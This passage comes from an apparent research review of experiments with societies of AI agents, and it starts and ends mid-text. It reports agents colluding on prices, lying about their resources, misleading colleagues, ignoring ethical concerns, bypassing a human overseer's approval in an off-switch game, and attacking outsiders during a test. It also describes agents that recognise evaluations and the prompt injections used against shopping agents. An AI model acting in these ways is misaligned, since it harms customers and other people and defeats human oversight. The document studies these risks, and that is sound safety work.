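Anthropic attributes the flooding of the queue to conformity among the agents, but incentives probably contributed too. An agent that asks more often than its neighbours has a better chance of a place, so even quite different agents might have flooded the queue. Running the queue with dissimilar agents would help show how much the agents' similarity mattered, and charging a small fee per request would help show how much the incentive did. The figures come from a single run. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on good practice, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

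In actual use, agents will have different owners, histories and models, and Anthropic expects them to vary more than its own agents did, though how much more is uncertain. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) warns that a market with millions of nominally independent participants can behave as if it had only a handful if they think alike. Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming-game experiments, cites the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, which found similarities between the answers of different language models. Agents that use models from several companies may therefore vary less than the number of companies suggests.

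### Fixing prices without speaking

Sellers have an incentive to keep prices high together. Anthropic tested this with a Bertrand game, a standard model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Three to eight agents bought at a wholesale price of 10, and each had to maximise its own profit. If they compete fully, each undercuts the others until the price is close to 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

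The sellers did not need to talk to keep prices high, because each could work out from the listings alone that undercutting the others could earn it less over time. Suppose five sellers each have a unit cost of 10, charge 15 and share 100 customers equally, so that each earns 20 × 5 = 100 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 wins every customer and earns 499 that round, but if the others then drop to 10, it earns nothing afterwards. If all five keep charging 15 for ten rounds, each earns 1,000.

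The test for collusion is how far above cost the sellers' shared price stays. Equal prices alone don't prove it, because full competition would also push every seller to the same price. Other simulations support Anthropic's interpretation. Baronchelli describes work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same for agents built on language models, and found that small changes to harmless-looking wording in the agents' instructions changed how far prices rose.

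Calvano's programs were not language models, so the result does not depend on a weakness in language models that a later version might fix. A more capable model told to maximise profit may find the high price sooner.

### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's open-source simulation of a two-sided market, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. In the Bertrand game, only the sellers were agents. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay for an offer it accepts. It starts without information about which businesses can meet its customer's needs or at what price, and the businesses do not know the customer's budget.

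The researchers invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want two dishes and free parking. Satisfaction is all or nothing, and the customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. V, the value of a suitable meal, is twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes usually cost $20, a suitable restaurant that charges $18 gives the customer a gain of $22, while one that charges $18 but has no parking causes a loss of $18.

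When the researchers gave assistants the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain close to the maximum possible. Customers gained less when assistants used an ordinary text search, and for most models the gain fell further as the search returned more businesses. Going from three results to 100 cut the total gain by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, by 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses however long the list was.

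One likely cause is that the assistants did not compare offers. In a separate test of offer order, they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third in its best test (60 per cent against 13.3). Taking the first offer harms customers only when a better one arrives later, and the harm grows over time if businesses respond by investing in faster replies instead of better food.

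The tendency to accept the first offer looks like a fairly shallow failure of ability, because an instruction to wait for three offers might fix much of it, but every model in the test had it. Resistance to one kind of error also did not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate, yet it accepted the first offer every time in some tests.

To test whether agents could be manipulated, the researchers let one business put misleading text in its description. Some versions claimed false awards or invented large numbers of happy customers, and others tried to frighten customers about rival restaurants. Two versions used *prompt injection*, which is text written to look like an instruction to the agent that reads it. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, though a strong prompt injection had some effect on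 Gemini in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. The small models also fell for fake credentials and invented popularity.

The ability to resist such tricks varied widely between models of about the same age. Businesses will still have an incentive to try them, because a business gains whenever it fools any customer's agent. The simulation covers only fixed tricks, since neither the businesses nor the assistants learned from earlier sales. A real business could rewrite its text every day until it fooled more agents.

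A seller may also gain, without lying, from sounding like the buyer's agent. Baronchelli cites a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable goods described by people or by language models. The models favoured the machine-written descriptions more than human judges did, which would put businesses whose descriptions are written by people at a disadvantage.

### Who gets the better deal?

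The side with the better agent might get better prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the others' agents on the office's messaging system, with no further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

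The researchers ran the same market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when the seller had a Haiku agent and $65 when the seller had an Opus agent.

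These two price effects nearly cancel if both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, since the price then rises by only 23 cents. Each person still has a reason to pay for the stronger model, even though much of the gain is money someone else loses. The inequality would therefore persist even with better models, as long as some people have better ones than others. The extra deals, however, can benefit both sides, since those trades would not otherwise have happened.

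Participants hardly noticed the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results from the Opus market. Anthropic reports that this split is compatible with chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference. The price estimates are also uncertain, because only two markets mixed the models and the 782 sales across all four versions are far from independent.

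Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to whether it sold an item or to the price it paid. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item, but mostly because they set higher asking prices. Participants chose their own instructions, so people who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways from those who asked for a friendly one.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) dealt with both weaknesses by re-running each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Again, the model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. Agents told to be tough still did slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial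 Times* reporting. Some cooperative agents knowingly accepted a less suitable book so that nobody would leave without one.

The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but even an agent that negotiated brilliantly would often have got the wrong book. A longer conversation would probably help more than a stronger model.

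### One company's agents, for a few hours

All of Anthropic's populations consisted of Claude models, and in the experiment with conflicting orders, all three agents in a run were copies of the same model. An agent can then predict its rival's next move well from what it would do itself. Mythos 5's truces may depend on this. An offer of peace might get no reply from another company's agent, or from one whose owner had forbidden it to give way. Microsoft tested models from several companies but reported results for one model at a time and did not study how a mixture would compete.

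The participants also had few reasons to cheat. Those in the two office markets were colleagues who would meet afterwards, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the first market especially competitive. Agents may cheat when more is at stake. 凤凰网 reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents over matters such as job and rental contracts. In one, an agent tried to use prompt injection to make its opponent reveal confidential information.

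Short runs don't show how a long shared history would affect agents' behavior. The conflict over the server lasted four hours, game-building lasted twelve, and the agent with the lying scout made at most 15 decisions. An agent that expected to meet the same partners for a year might lie less, because it would have a reputation to lose. It might also collude more, because it would have longer to profit from high prices and more chances to punish a rival that undercut it. The results so far do not show which effect would be larger.

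These experiments also didn't replace losing agents with copies of the winners. If they had, tough negotiators with even a slight advantage could have gradually displaced the agents that gave up a good book so that everyone could have one.

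## Can a society's behaviour be predicted from its members?

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, so it matters whether agents that pass a safety test individually will also pass it as a group. Many researchers say they may not, because safety "does not compose". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises anyone deploying several agents to test them together, even if each has already passed as safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, saying that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations".

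### What the claim means and what would refute it

The weakest form of the claim is that some groups of individually safe agents are unsafe together. One example is enough to prove this, and *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes the smallest kind. Suppose one agent can read customer records and another can send email outside the company. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. Such a case needs only three capabilities (here reading, sending and leaking) and a rule that the third requires both of the others. No experiment could refute this form of the claim, but proving it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

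A more useful form names the agents, the environment and the test. Let p be the probability that an agent fails when it does the same work alone. If N agents failed independently, the probability of at least one failure would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of ten agents fails in 5 per cent of solo runs, and their failures are independent, at least one should fail in about 40 per cent of group runs. A group failure rate of 40 per cent is therefore no evidence that safety fails to compose. Safety fails to compose if the group fails clearly more often than this, or in a way that no member could alone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in groups of agents, warns that people can mistake any failure in a group for one that depends on interaction. If groups repeatedly failed no more often than the solo runs predicted, that would refute the claim that safety fails to compose for those agents in that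 environment.

In the naming game, Flint and colleagues predicted a population's choice from a single agent's recorded responses. Their method works because it tests the agent in the situations it would face in a group. This result refutes the most sweeping objection to such prediction, that no test of individual agents can predict what the group will do.

### Two agents and an off switch

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that two agents that are each corrigible alone can fail to be corrigible together.

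They start with one agent, which can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The action is worth u to both the agent and the person. The agent is unsure of u. The person knows it but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

e^(u/β) ÷ (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting helps because the person will usually block a harmful action, but the person may also block a good one, so a sufficiently confident agent would rather act. If the agent's belief about u is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

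|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

With σ and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if μ lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one marketing manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. The agents choose at the same time, but their reasoning can be followed in steps:

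1. If agent 2 switches itself off, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 would do the same in its place, so each agent is corrigible alone.
2. If agent 2 waits instead, the manager might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1 now expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches.
3. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too.
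4. Agent 1 then has no reason to go back to waiting, because it expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting.

Both agents have bypassed the manager, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited.

The example is sensitive to its assumptions. The agents start very close to the limit of 0.5, and if the manager never made mistakes, waiting could never be worse than acting and the problem would disappear. The agents also can't talk to each other or learn, and they share one principal. If the values of the two campaigns added up, the other campaign would contribute the same amount whatever an agent did, and both agents would wait. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents, but that small departures from additive values can change the result. For example, suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from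 its own campaign would wait if it were alone, but if the other agent launches, it expects to add 0.55 and so launches too.

The proof also shows that, when the other agent acts, the same formula should instead be applied to what an agent expects to *add* to the result. In the advertising example, agent 1 expects to add 0.384, and its uncertainty about that amount is small enough to lower the limit to 0.16. Anyone who knew the agents' beliefs and how the campaigns combined could have predicted the launch.

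Sometimes even that knowledge is not enough to predict the outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' agents responding to a cyber threat. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, so the same two agents could both wait or both act, depending on what each expects the other to do.

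### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 12 tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics. In ten, the model had to write a consulting proposal on a problem, such as how to raise a regional bank's profits, that real companies had allegedly solved by breaking the law. In another, it had to program a news recommender for a site where fake stories attract more views. In the last, it had to program a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

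Either a single agent or an organisation of agents running the same model did each task. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better at business on average and worse at ethics. On the consulting tasks, their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. A language model assigned the scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals also found the organisations' work less ethical.

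The transcripts suggest why. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections didn't consider ethics. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing those agents. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a balanced ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Adding reviewers does not reliably help, because each agent may leave ethical concerns to another agent.

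A newer model, Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap on two kinds of task but not on the third. The table shows the single agent's lead in ethics on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the consulting tasks, the organisations' business advantage also shrank, from 0.55 to 0.06. For OpenAI's GPT models, Shen and colleagues found an ethics gap in only a few scenarios. They claim only that such gaps exist in realistic settings, and the results support that. The size of the gap depends on both the model and the task, so a developer can't assume either that safe agents will form a safe organisation or that they won't.

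These organisations were teams with a common goal, not societies. *Worse Together* (2026) studied agents that serve different users and found that giving each user a separate agent can by itself make the group's results worse. It notes that a team leader might help, but that systems that form on their own may not have one.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents live for weeks. The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and agents can read live news and search the internet.

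The town has more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, such as walking, sending messages and writing a diary. About 40 more appear when they seem relevant, and the rest depend on circumstances such as location. For example, an agent can do research only at the library. Each agent has three kinds of memory: a timestamped record of events, a diary of its own summaries, and a list of its relationships with labels such as ally or rival.

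Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. To recharge, an agent must go home and spend credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. An agent can also steal up to ten credits at a time from a neighbour. At the town hall, agents can propose new laws, new tools, or the creation or removal of an agent. If 70 per cent of all agents support a proposal, it passes and a hidden administrator program carries it out.

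Emergence AI ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days. The worlds had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in their models. The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. "Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, and their totals come from the company's own post, *Emergence World*.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles in the constitution |
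|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | Few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any world, about 55% in favour | 15 |

The GPT-5-mini agents were almost harmless but failed to keep themselves alive. The Claude world had no crime, so a test for violence alone would have given it a perfect score, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 messages, its agents told others that they had no credits and would soon shut down, although the town's ledger showed that they had some. Many of these messages repeated one claim to several neighbours, so there were far fewer than 18 separate lies.

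The 98 per cent approval may partly be due to the voting rule. A proposal passed as soon as six agents besides the proposer supported it, so the other three may never have voted. Proposals received an average of 5.7 votes.

### The same model among different neighbours

Akkil and colleagues also calculated what share of each model's actions broke an explicit rule.

| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed world |
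|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They call these changes "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the norms around it. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil adds that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way.

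The Claude figure rests on three actions by one agent, Kade. On day 10, after the Gemini agent Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. In the Claude world, Kade took 1,826 actions without breaking a rule. Even at its rule-breaking rate from the mixed world, it would have had about a one in four chance of breaking none in that many actions. Nobody burned down its home in the Claude world, so Kade may have been as ready to retaliate there but had no occasion to. A test that gave a single agent the same provocation might have shown this.

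Grok's rate fell much more, but differences in the agents' roles could also explain the fall. The three Grok agents in the mixed world were a scientist, a tool designer and an intelligence specialist, while the rate for the Grok world covers all ten roles. Two of the agents in the Grok world's first fights were its conflict mediator and its resource strategist, roles that Gemini agents held in the mixed world. It would be fairer to compare only the same three roles in both worlds.

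Results from the separate worlds can be used to make a rough prediction for the mixed one. If every agent in the mixed world had broken rules as often as its model did among its own kind, there would have been about 385 violations. The paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, though the company gives a higher total of 352, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. Measured against the breakdown, the prediction is right that Gemini agents were the main offenders but about 60 per cent too high for total violations. The same method would have predicted five survivors, since all the Claude and Gemini agents survived among their own kind, but only three agents survived in the mixed world.

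### How much the five worlds can show

The published figures come from one run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report the same broad outcome each time, but they didn't publish figures from the other runs, so readers can't judge how much the results varied.

The models were also poorly matched. Three were budget models, while Sonnet 4.6 is larger and more expensive. The Grok agents used a version that does not reason before answering. Part of the difference between the worlds may therefore come from the models' general ability rather than how each company trains its models to behave.

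The town's design encourages conflict. Agents need "influence", and their instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain it, while also describing violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role is to "manufacture productive conflict" by means that include physical confrontation, and its instructions describe complacency as the enemy. In the Grok world, the mediator joined the first recorded fight with the words "punch the complacency out!" It seems to have been obeying its role at least as much as showing a criminal character. Every world had the same roles, so the roles alone can't explain the differences between worlds, but a model that follows such instructions more literally will commit more crimes. A newsletter essay, *The World that deleted itself* (2026), similarly warns against treating a designed environment as neutral.

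Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Verdict, the company builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. In its post, the company concludes that future AI systems need formally verified safety, meaning safeguards mathematically proven to work. The experiment doesn't directly support that conclusion, because none of its worlds had such safeguards.

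Press coverage often treated the outcomes as traits of the models. The headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude "the safest" and says Grok committed 180 crimes. *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais) also gives the results "model by model". Akkil and colleagues say they are not ranking models, but they encourage the press's reading when they write that a high crime count under identical rules points to the model and not the environment. To separate the two, they would have to vary the environment as well. Even within the mixed world, the three Gemini agents differed greatly. Two of them committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the third committed three.

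Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers think the agents turned to crime because they had time to develop distinct personalities. This explanation does not fit the Grok world, where five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

### What early signs and small groups can forecast

Akkil and colleagues suggest that the first week of a run could give early warning of how it will end. They publish daily counts of every action that a language model flagged as a violation. The counts include false alarms and failed attempts, so they are higher than the crime totals, but they show how each world developed.

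| World | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 7 | Last day (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 51 | 244 | All dead | All dead |
| Gemini | 14 | 90 | 249 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 5 | 30 | 127 | 600 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 12 | 23 | All dead |
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

By day 3, an observer could have picked out the worlds with the most trouble, but the amount of trouble was harder to predict. At their first-week pace, the Gemini and mixed worlds would have reached about 605 and 308 flags, roughly half to three-fifths of their actual totals. Nothing in the first week pointed to the mixed world's worst day, when it gained 162 flags, or to the plateau that followed. The paper suggests that the plateau might reflect growing restraint, but the company's post links it to the deaths of seven agents, which is a simpler explanation.

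The language model flagged no deception in the Claude world until day 10, so the agents would also have seemed honest in a week-long trial. Early signs are more useful for predicting behaviour that starts at once and continues than behaviour that needs a trigger, such as running short of credits.

It is also unclear whether the early signs improved predictions beyond what could be predicted from knowing which model was running. Only one run per world was published, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the predictive value of the early signs. A test could run each model many times, show forecasters only the first few days of each run, and check whether they could predict which runs of the *same* model would end badly. Emergence AI claims in its post that agent societies reach sudden tipping points, which would make such forecasts difficult, but crime in the Gemini world rose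 almost steadily.

Tests in small groups work best when the behaviour doesn't depend on group size. Shen and colleagues varied the size of their consulting organisations, from 3 to 16 agents, and their structure, and the ethics gap did not depend strongly on either. A developer could probably have detected the gap with three agents. Group size did change the results in Anthropic's game-building experiment and in the naming game, in one case only at about 10,000 agents.

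Emergence World always started with ten agents, who could all know one another and vote in the same town hall. It therefore provides no evidence about a town of 10,000, where most residents would be strangers. Running groups of 10, 30 and 100 would show whether the crime rate changes with size. If the rate were still changing at 100, there would be little reason to apply the results to a town of 10,000.

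## When do findings from a simulation hold outside it?

Suppose a company wants to know whether the thefts and fires in Emergence World suggest that its own agents might do harm. The figures are useful only if the program works as described, the simulated agents behave like the company's agents, and the finding holds in an office as well as in a small town. A simulation can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others, and each requires different evidence.

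### Three questions about one simulated office

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated office that is useful for telling these questions apart. They gave five personal agents accounts on a mock version of the messaging service Slack and had them divide four employees between two tasks. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told friends in private messages that they refused to work with a colleague, Bob, who had harassed them, but one of them had to join him. The agents' instructions forbade them to reveal private matters, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. Alice's and Carol's agents could mislead the others, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give way. In the main experiment, 107 of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol made false or misleading claims without being told to.

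Researchers can check whether a simulation works as described by running cases with known answers and reading the logs. In one of the office experiments, the calendar tool showed an empty day if an agent entered the same start and end date. Bob's agent therefore treated him as free all day and proposed the wrong hour for a meeting. Taraz and colleagues discarded those runs, but the fault could have distorted their results about excuses if they had missed it. In a more serious case, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

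Findings are more likely to hold outside a simulation if its agents behave like deployed ones. Using the same model is not enough, because a deployed agent also has a harness, tools, its owner's instructions and perhaps months of stored memories. The best evidence would come from recreating a few hundred situations from deployed agents' logs in the simulation and comparing what the agents do. If deployed agents ask their owners for help in 30 per cent of difficult cases and simulated ones do so in 2 per cent, the simulation reproduces their behaviour poorly, even if their messages sound similar.

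To learn whether a finding holds in a different setting, researchers have to change the setting and test the finding again. In another version of the office, a scripted colleague asked to meet Alice at 4 pm, which was also Bob's only free hour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in the main experiment, described the 4 pm meeting as fixed and used it as an excuse to avoid Bob in 8 of 10 runs. All 20 Kimi K3 agents had misled others in the main experiment, but only 2 of 10 used this excuse.

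The meeting was not really fixed. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, she worked with him in all 62 usable runs, and in 58 of them her agent declined the 4 pm slot or asked to move it. Ranking models by honesty in one version of the office would therefore have poorly predicted their ranking in the other. The version with the excuse also had stricter confidentiality rules, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change.

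### The argument over simulated people

The longest-running dispute about validity concerns simulations in which language models stand in for people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 of them, including Smallville, Project Sid and OASIS. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as the researchers' own impressions or ratings by crowd-workers. Some researchers used a language model to judge whether the simulated people were believable.

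Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by its *operational validity*, that is, whether its output is accurate enough for its purpose in the conditions in which people intend to use it. Even a careful statistical comparison doesn't establish this if it measures the wrong thing. Researchers usually build a simulated social network to test how its ranking algorithm or other features affect its users, but many then check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. That resemblance is irrelevant unless the algorithm responds to writing style. Checking when and how users react to one another would be more useful.

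The review also found that most studies relied on a single run. It states that none did the sensitivity analysis needed to identify which settings mattered, although it lists several that varied a prompt or a personality.

Larooij and Törnberg describe two ways to make a simulation trustworthy: calibrate it carefully against real data, or make it so simple that its mechanism is clear, as Schelling did. They doubt that language models suit either approach, because the models are hard to calibrate and too complicated to explain. In the journal version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, they add that a model may be repeating results from its training data, a problem that also affects the naming game.

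Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept many of the weaknesses but think researchers can overcome them. They name five: too little diversity, bias about particular groups, sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please), "alienness" (humanlike answers produced by unhumanlike processes) and poor generalisation to new situations. In one game that illustrates the lack of diversity, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and gets a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Language models nearly always choose 19 or 20, while people's choices vary widely around a median of 17.

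The best evidence Anthis and colleagues cite for simulating human participants with language models is a study by Hewitt and colleagues covering 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the experiments' effects scored 91 per cent on an adjusted measure of correlation, compared with 84 per cent for laypeople's predictions. In another study, simulations of 1,052 individuals, each based on a long interview, predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Anthis and colleagues conclude that such simulations are ready for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. For more ambitious uses, they want tests on data the model cannot have seen, and they encourage researchers to register the simulation's predictions before collecting human data.

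The two papers are partly about different kinds of study. Larooij and Törnberg excluded studies whose agents do not affect one another, and the two successes just described come from such studies. Being able to predict how people answer a survey on their own is little help in predicting what they will do in a crowd, as Granovetter's rioters show. So the defence is fairly convincing for surveys, but it hardly weakens the criticism of simulated populations.

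### What changes when the agents are the subject

Some of these objections lose their force if nobody is trying to imitate people.

| Objection | If agents stand in for people | If the agents are the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated politeness and stereotypes | The simulated people are inaccurate | A finding, if deployed agents have the same habits |
| Too little variety | Real populations differ more | A finding, if the mix of models and owners is realistic |
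| Unhumanlike reasoning | The resemblance may fail in new situations | No longer an objection |
| Recall of published studies | A known result looks like a discovery | Deployed agents may recall studies too, but perhaps not in an unfamiliar setting |
| One run, few variations | The outcome may be a fluke | The same |
| Checks on irrelevant features | Believable text proves little | The same |
| Causes hidden inside the model | Explanations are uncertain | The same |

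Studying agents for their own sake, rather than as stand-ins for people, has a large practical advantage because a researcher can put a real shopping agent in a simulation, with its model, harness and instructions intact, but cannot do the same with a real voter. Fidelity then depends on how accurately the researcher copies the agent's software and its surroundings.

Fourteen of the 35 simulations in the review relied mainly on well-known social patterns, such as the tendency of a few members of a network to have most of the connections. A disadvantage of this approach is that there is no comparable body of facts about societies of deployed AI agents. Companies hold most of the records that could supply those facts, and a pattern from last year may already be out of date because the agents now run on new models.

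### Agents that suspect a test

A person in a psychology experiment may behave well because a scientist is watching. An agent that recognises it is in a simulation might do the same, and then its good behaviour would not carry over to real use. An agent could also behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because it may be less careful if it believes that nobody in its world is real.

A model can recognise a test when asked without raising the possibility unprompted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, could tell an evaluation from real use, but the Opus model raised the possibility unprompted less often.

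Taraz and colleagues measured unprompted suspicion in their simulated office by examining the written reasoning of 350 agents. There were five agents in each of 70 runs, on seven models whose reasoning can be inspected. Ninety agents (26 per cent) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. Another 38 noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because its clock moved forward each time they used a tool. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of the 90 suspicious agents. Among agents running on those two models, 71 per cent were suspicious, compared with 8 per cent for the other five models.

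Suspicion did not make much difference to honesty. Among the agents acting for Alice and Carol, 83 per cent of those that suspected a test misled others, against 74 per cent of those that noticed nothing. This gap arose mostly because the DeepSeek models were both more suspicious and more deceptive. Among agents using the faster DeepSeek model, 15 of 16 suspicious agents and 3 of 4 unsuspecting ones misled others. For the larger model, the figures were 11 of 15 and 4 of 5. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers also did not control which agents became suspicious. They could test the effect directly by adding clues, such as a jumping clock, to a randomly chosen half of the runs.

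It is hard to measure how often agents suspect they are in a simulation, even when their reasoning is visible. A language model picked out 3,768 sentences that might show such suspicion, but a closer check found that only 38 per cent treated the world as constructed. In many of the others, agents correctly described themselves as AI assistants that wake when a message arrives. Keyword searches can also overcount. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search through 1,680 test samples in which most hits had an innocent explanation, such as a task that involved evaluating reports. The same search could also undercount, because it could not cover encrypted reasoning or suspicions that a model never put into words.

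Groups make the problem worse, because one agent can tell the rest. If each agent has an 8 per cent chance of suspecting a test, independently of the others, the chance that at least one in a population of 50 does so is

1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98

Nobody has shown that agents' suspicions of being in a simulation spread through a population, but a researcher could search the agents' messages for them. The researcher could also remove some obvious clues by using realistic clocks and timestamps.

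In July 2026 Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible for misconduct, but good behaviour deserves less trust when an agent suspects it is being tested, because the agent may be behaving well only to pass.

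### Closed and connected environments

The surest way to make the internet in a simulation realistic is to use the real one. Live websites have current prices, badly designed forms, and real people pursuing their own goals. But they change from hour to hour, so no later run can start from the same state. What agents do in one run can also affect the next. If an agent posts an advertisement, agents in the next run may find it, and the two runs are then no longer independent.

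Closed environments use substitutes, which differ in what they let an agent do.

| Part of the environment | What agents can do | Can a run repeat it exactly? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded web pages | Read what someone saved | Yes | No reply to a new search or a completed form |
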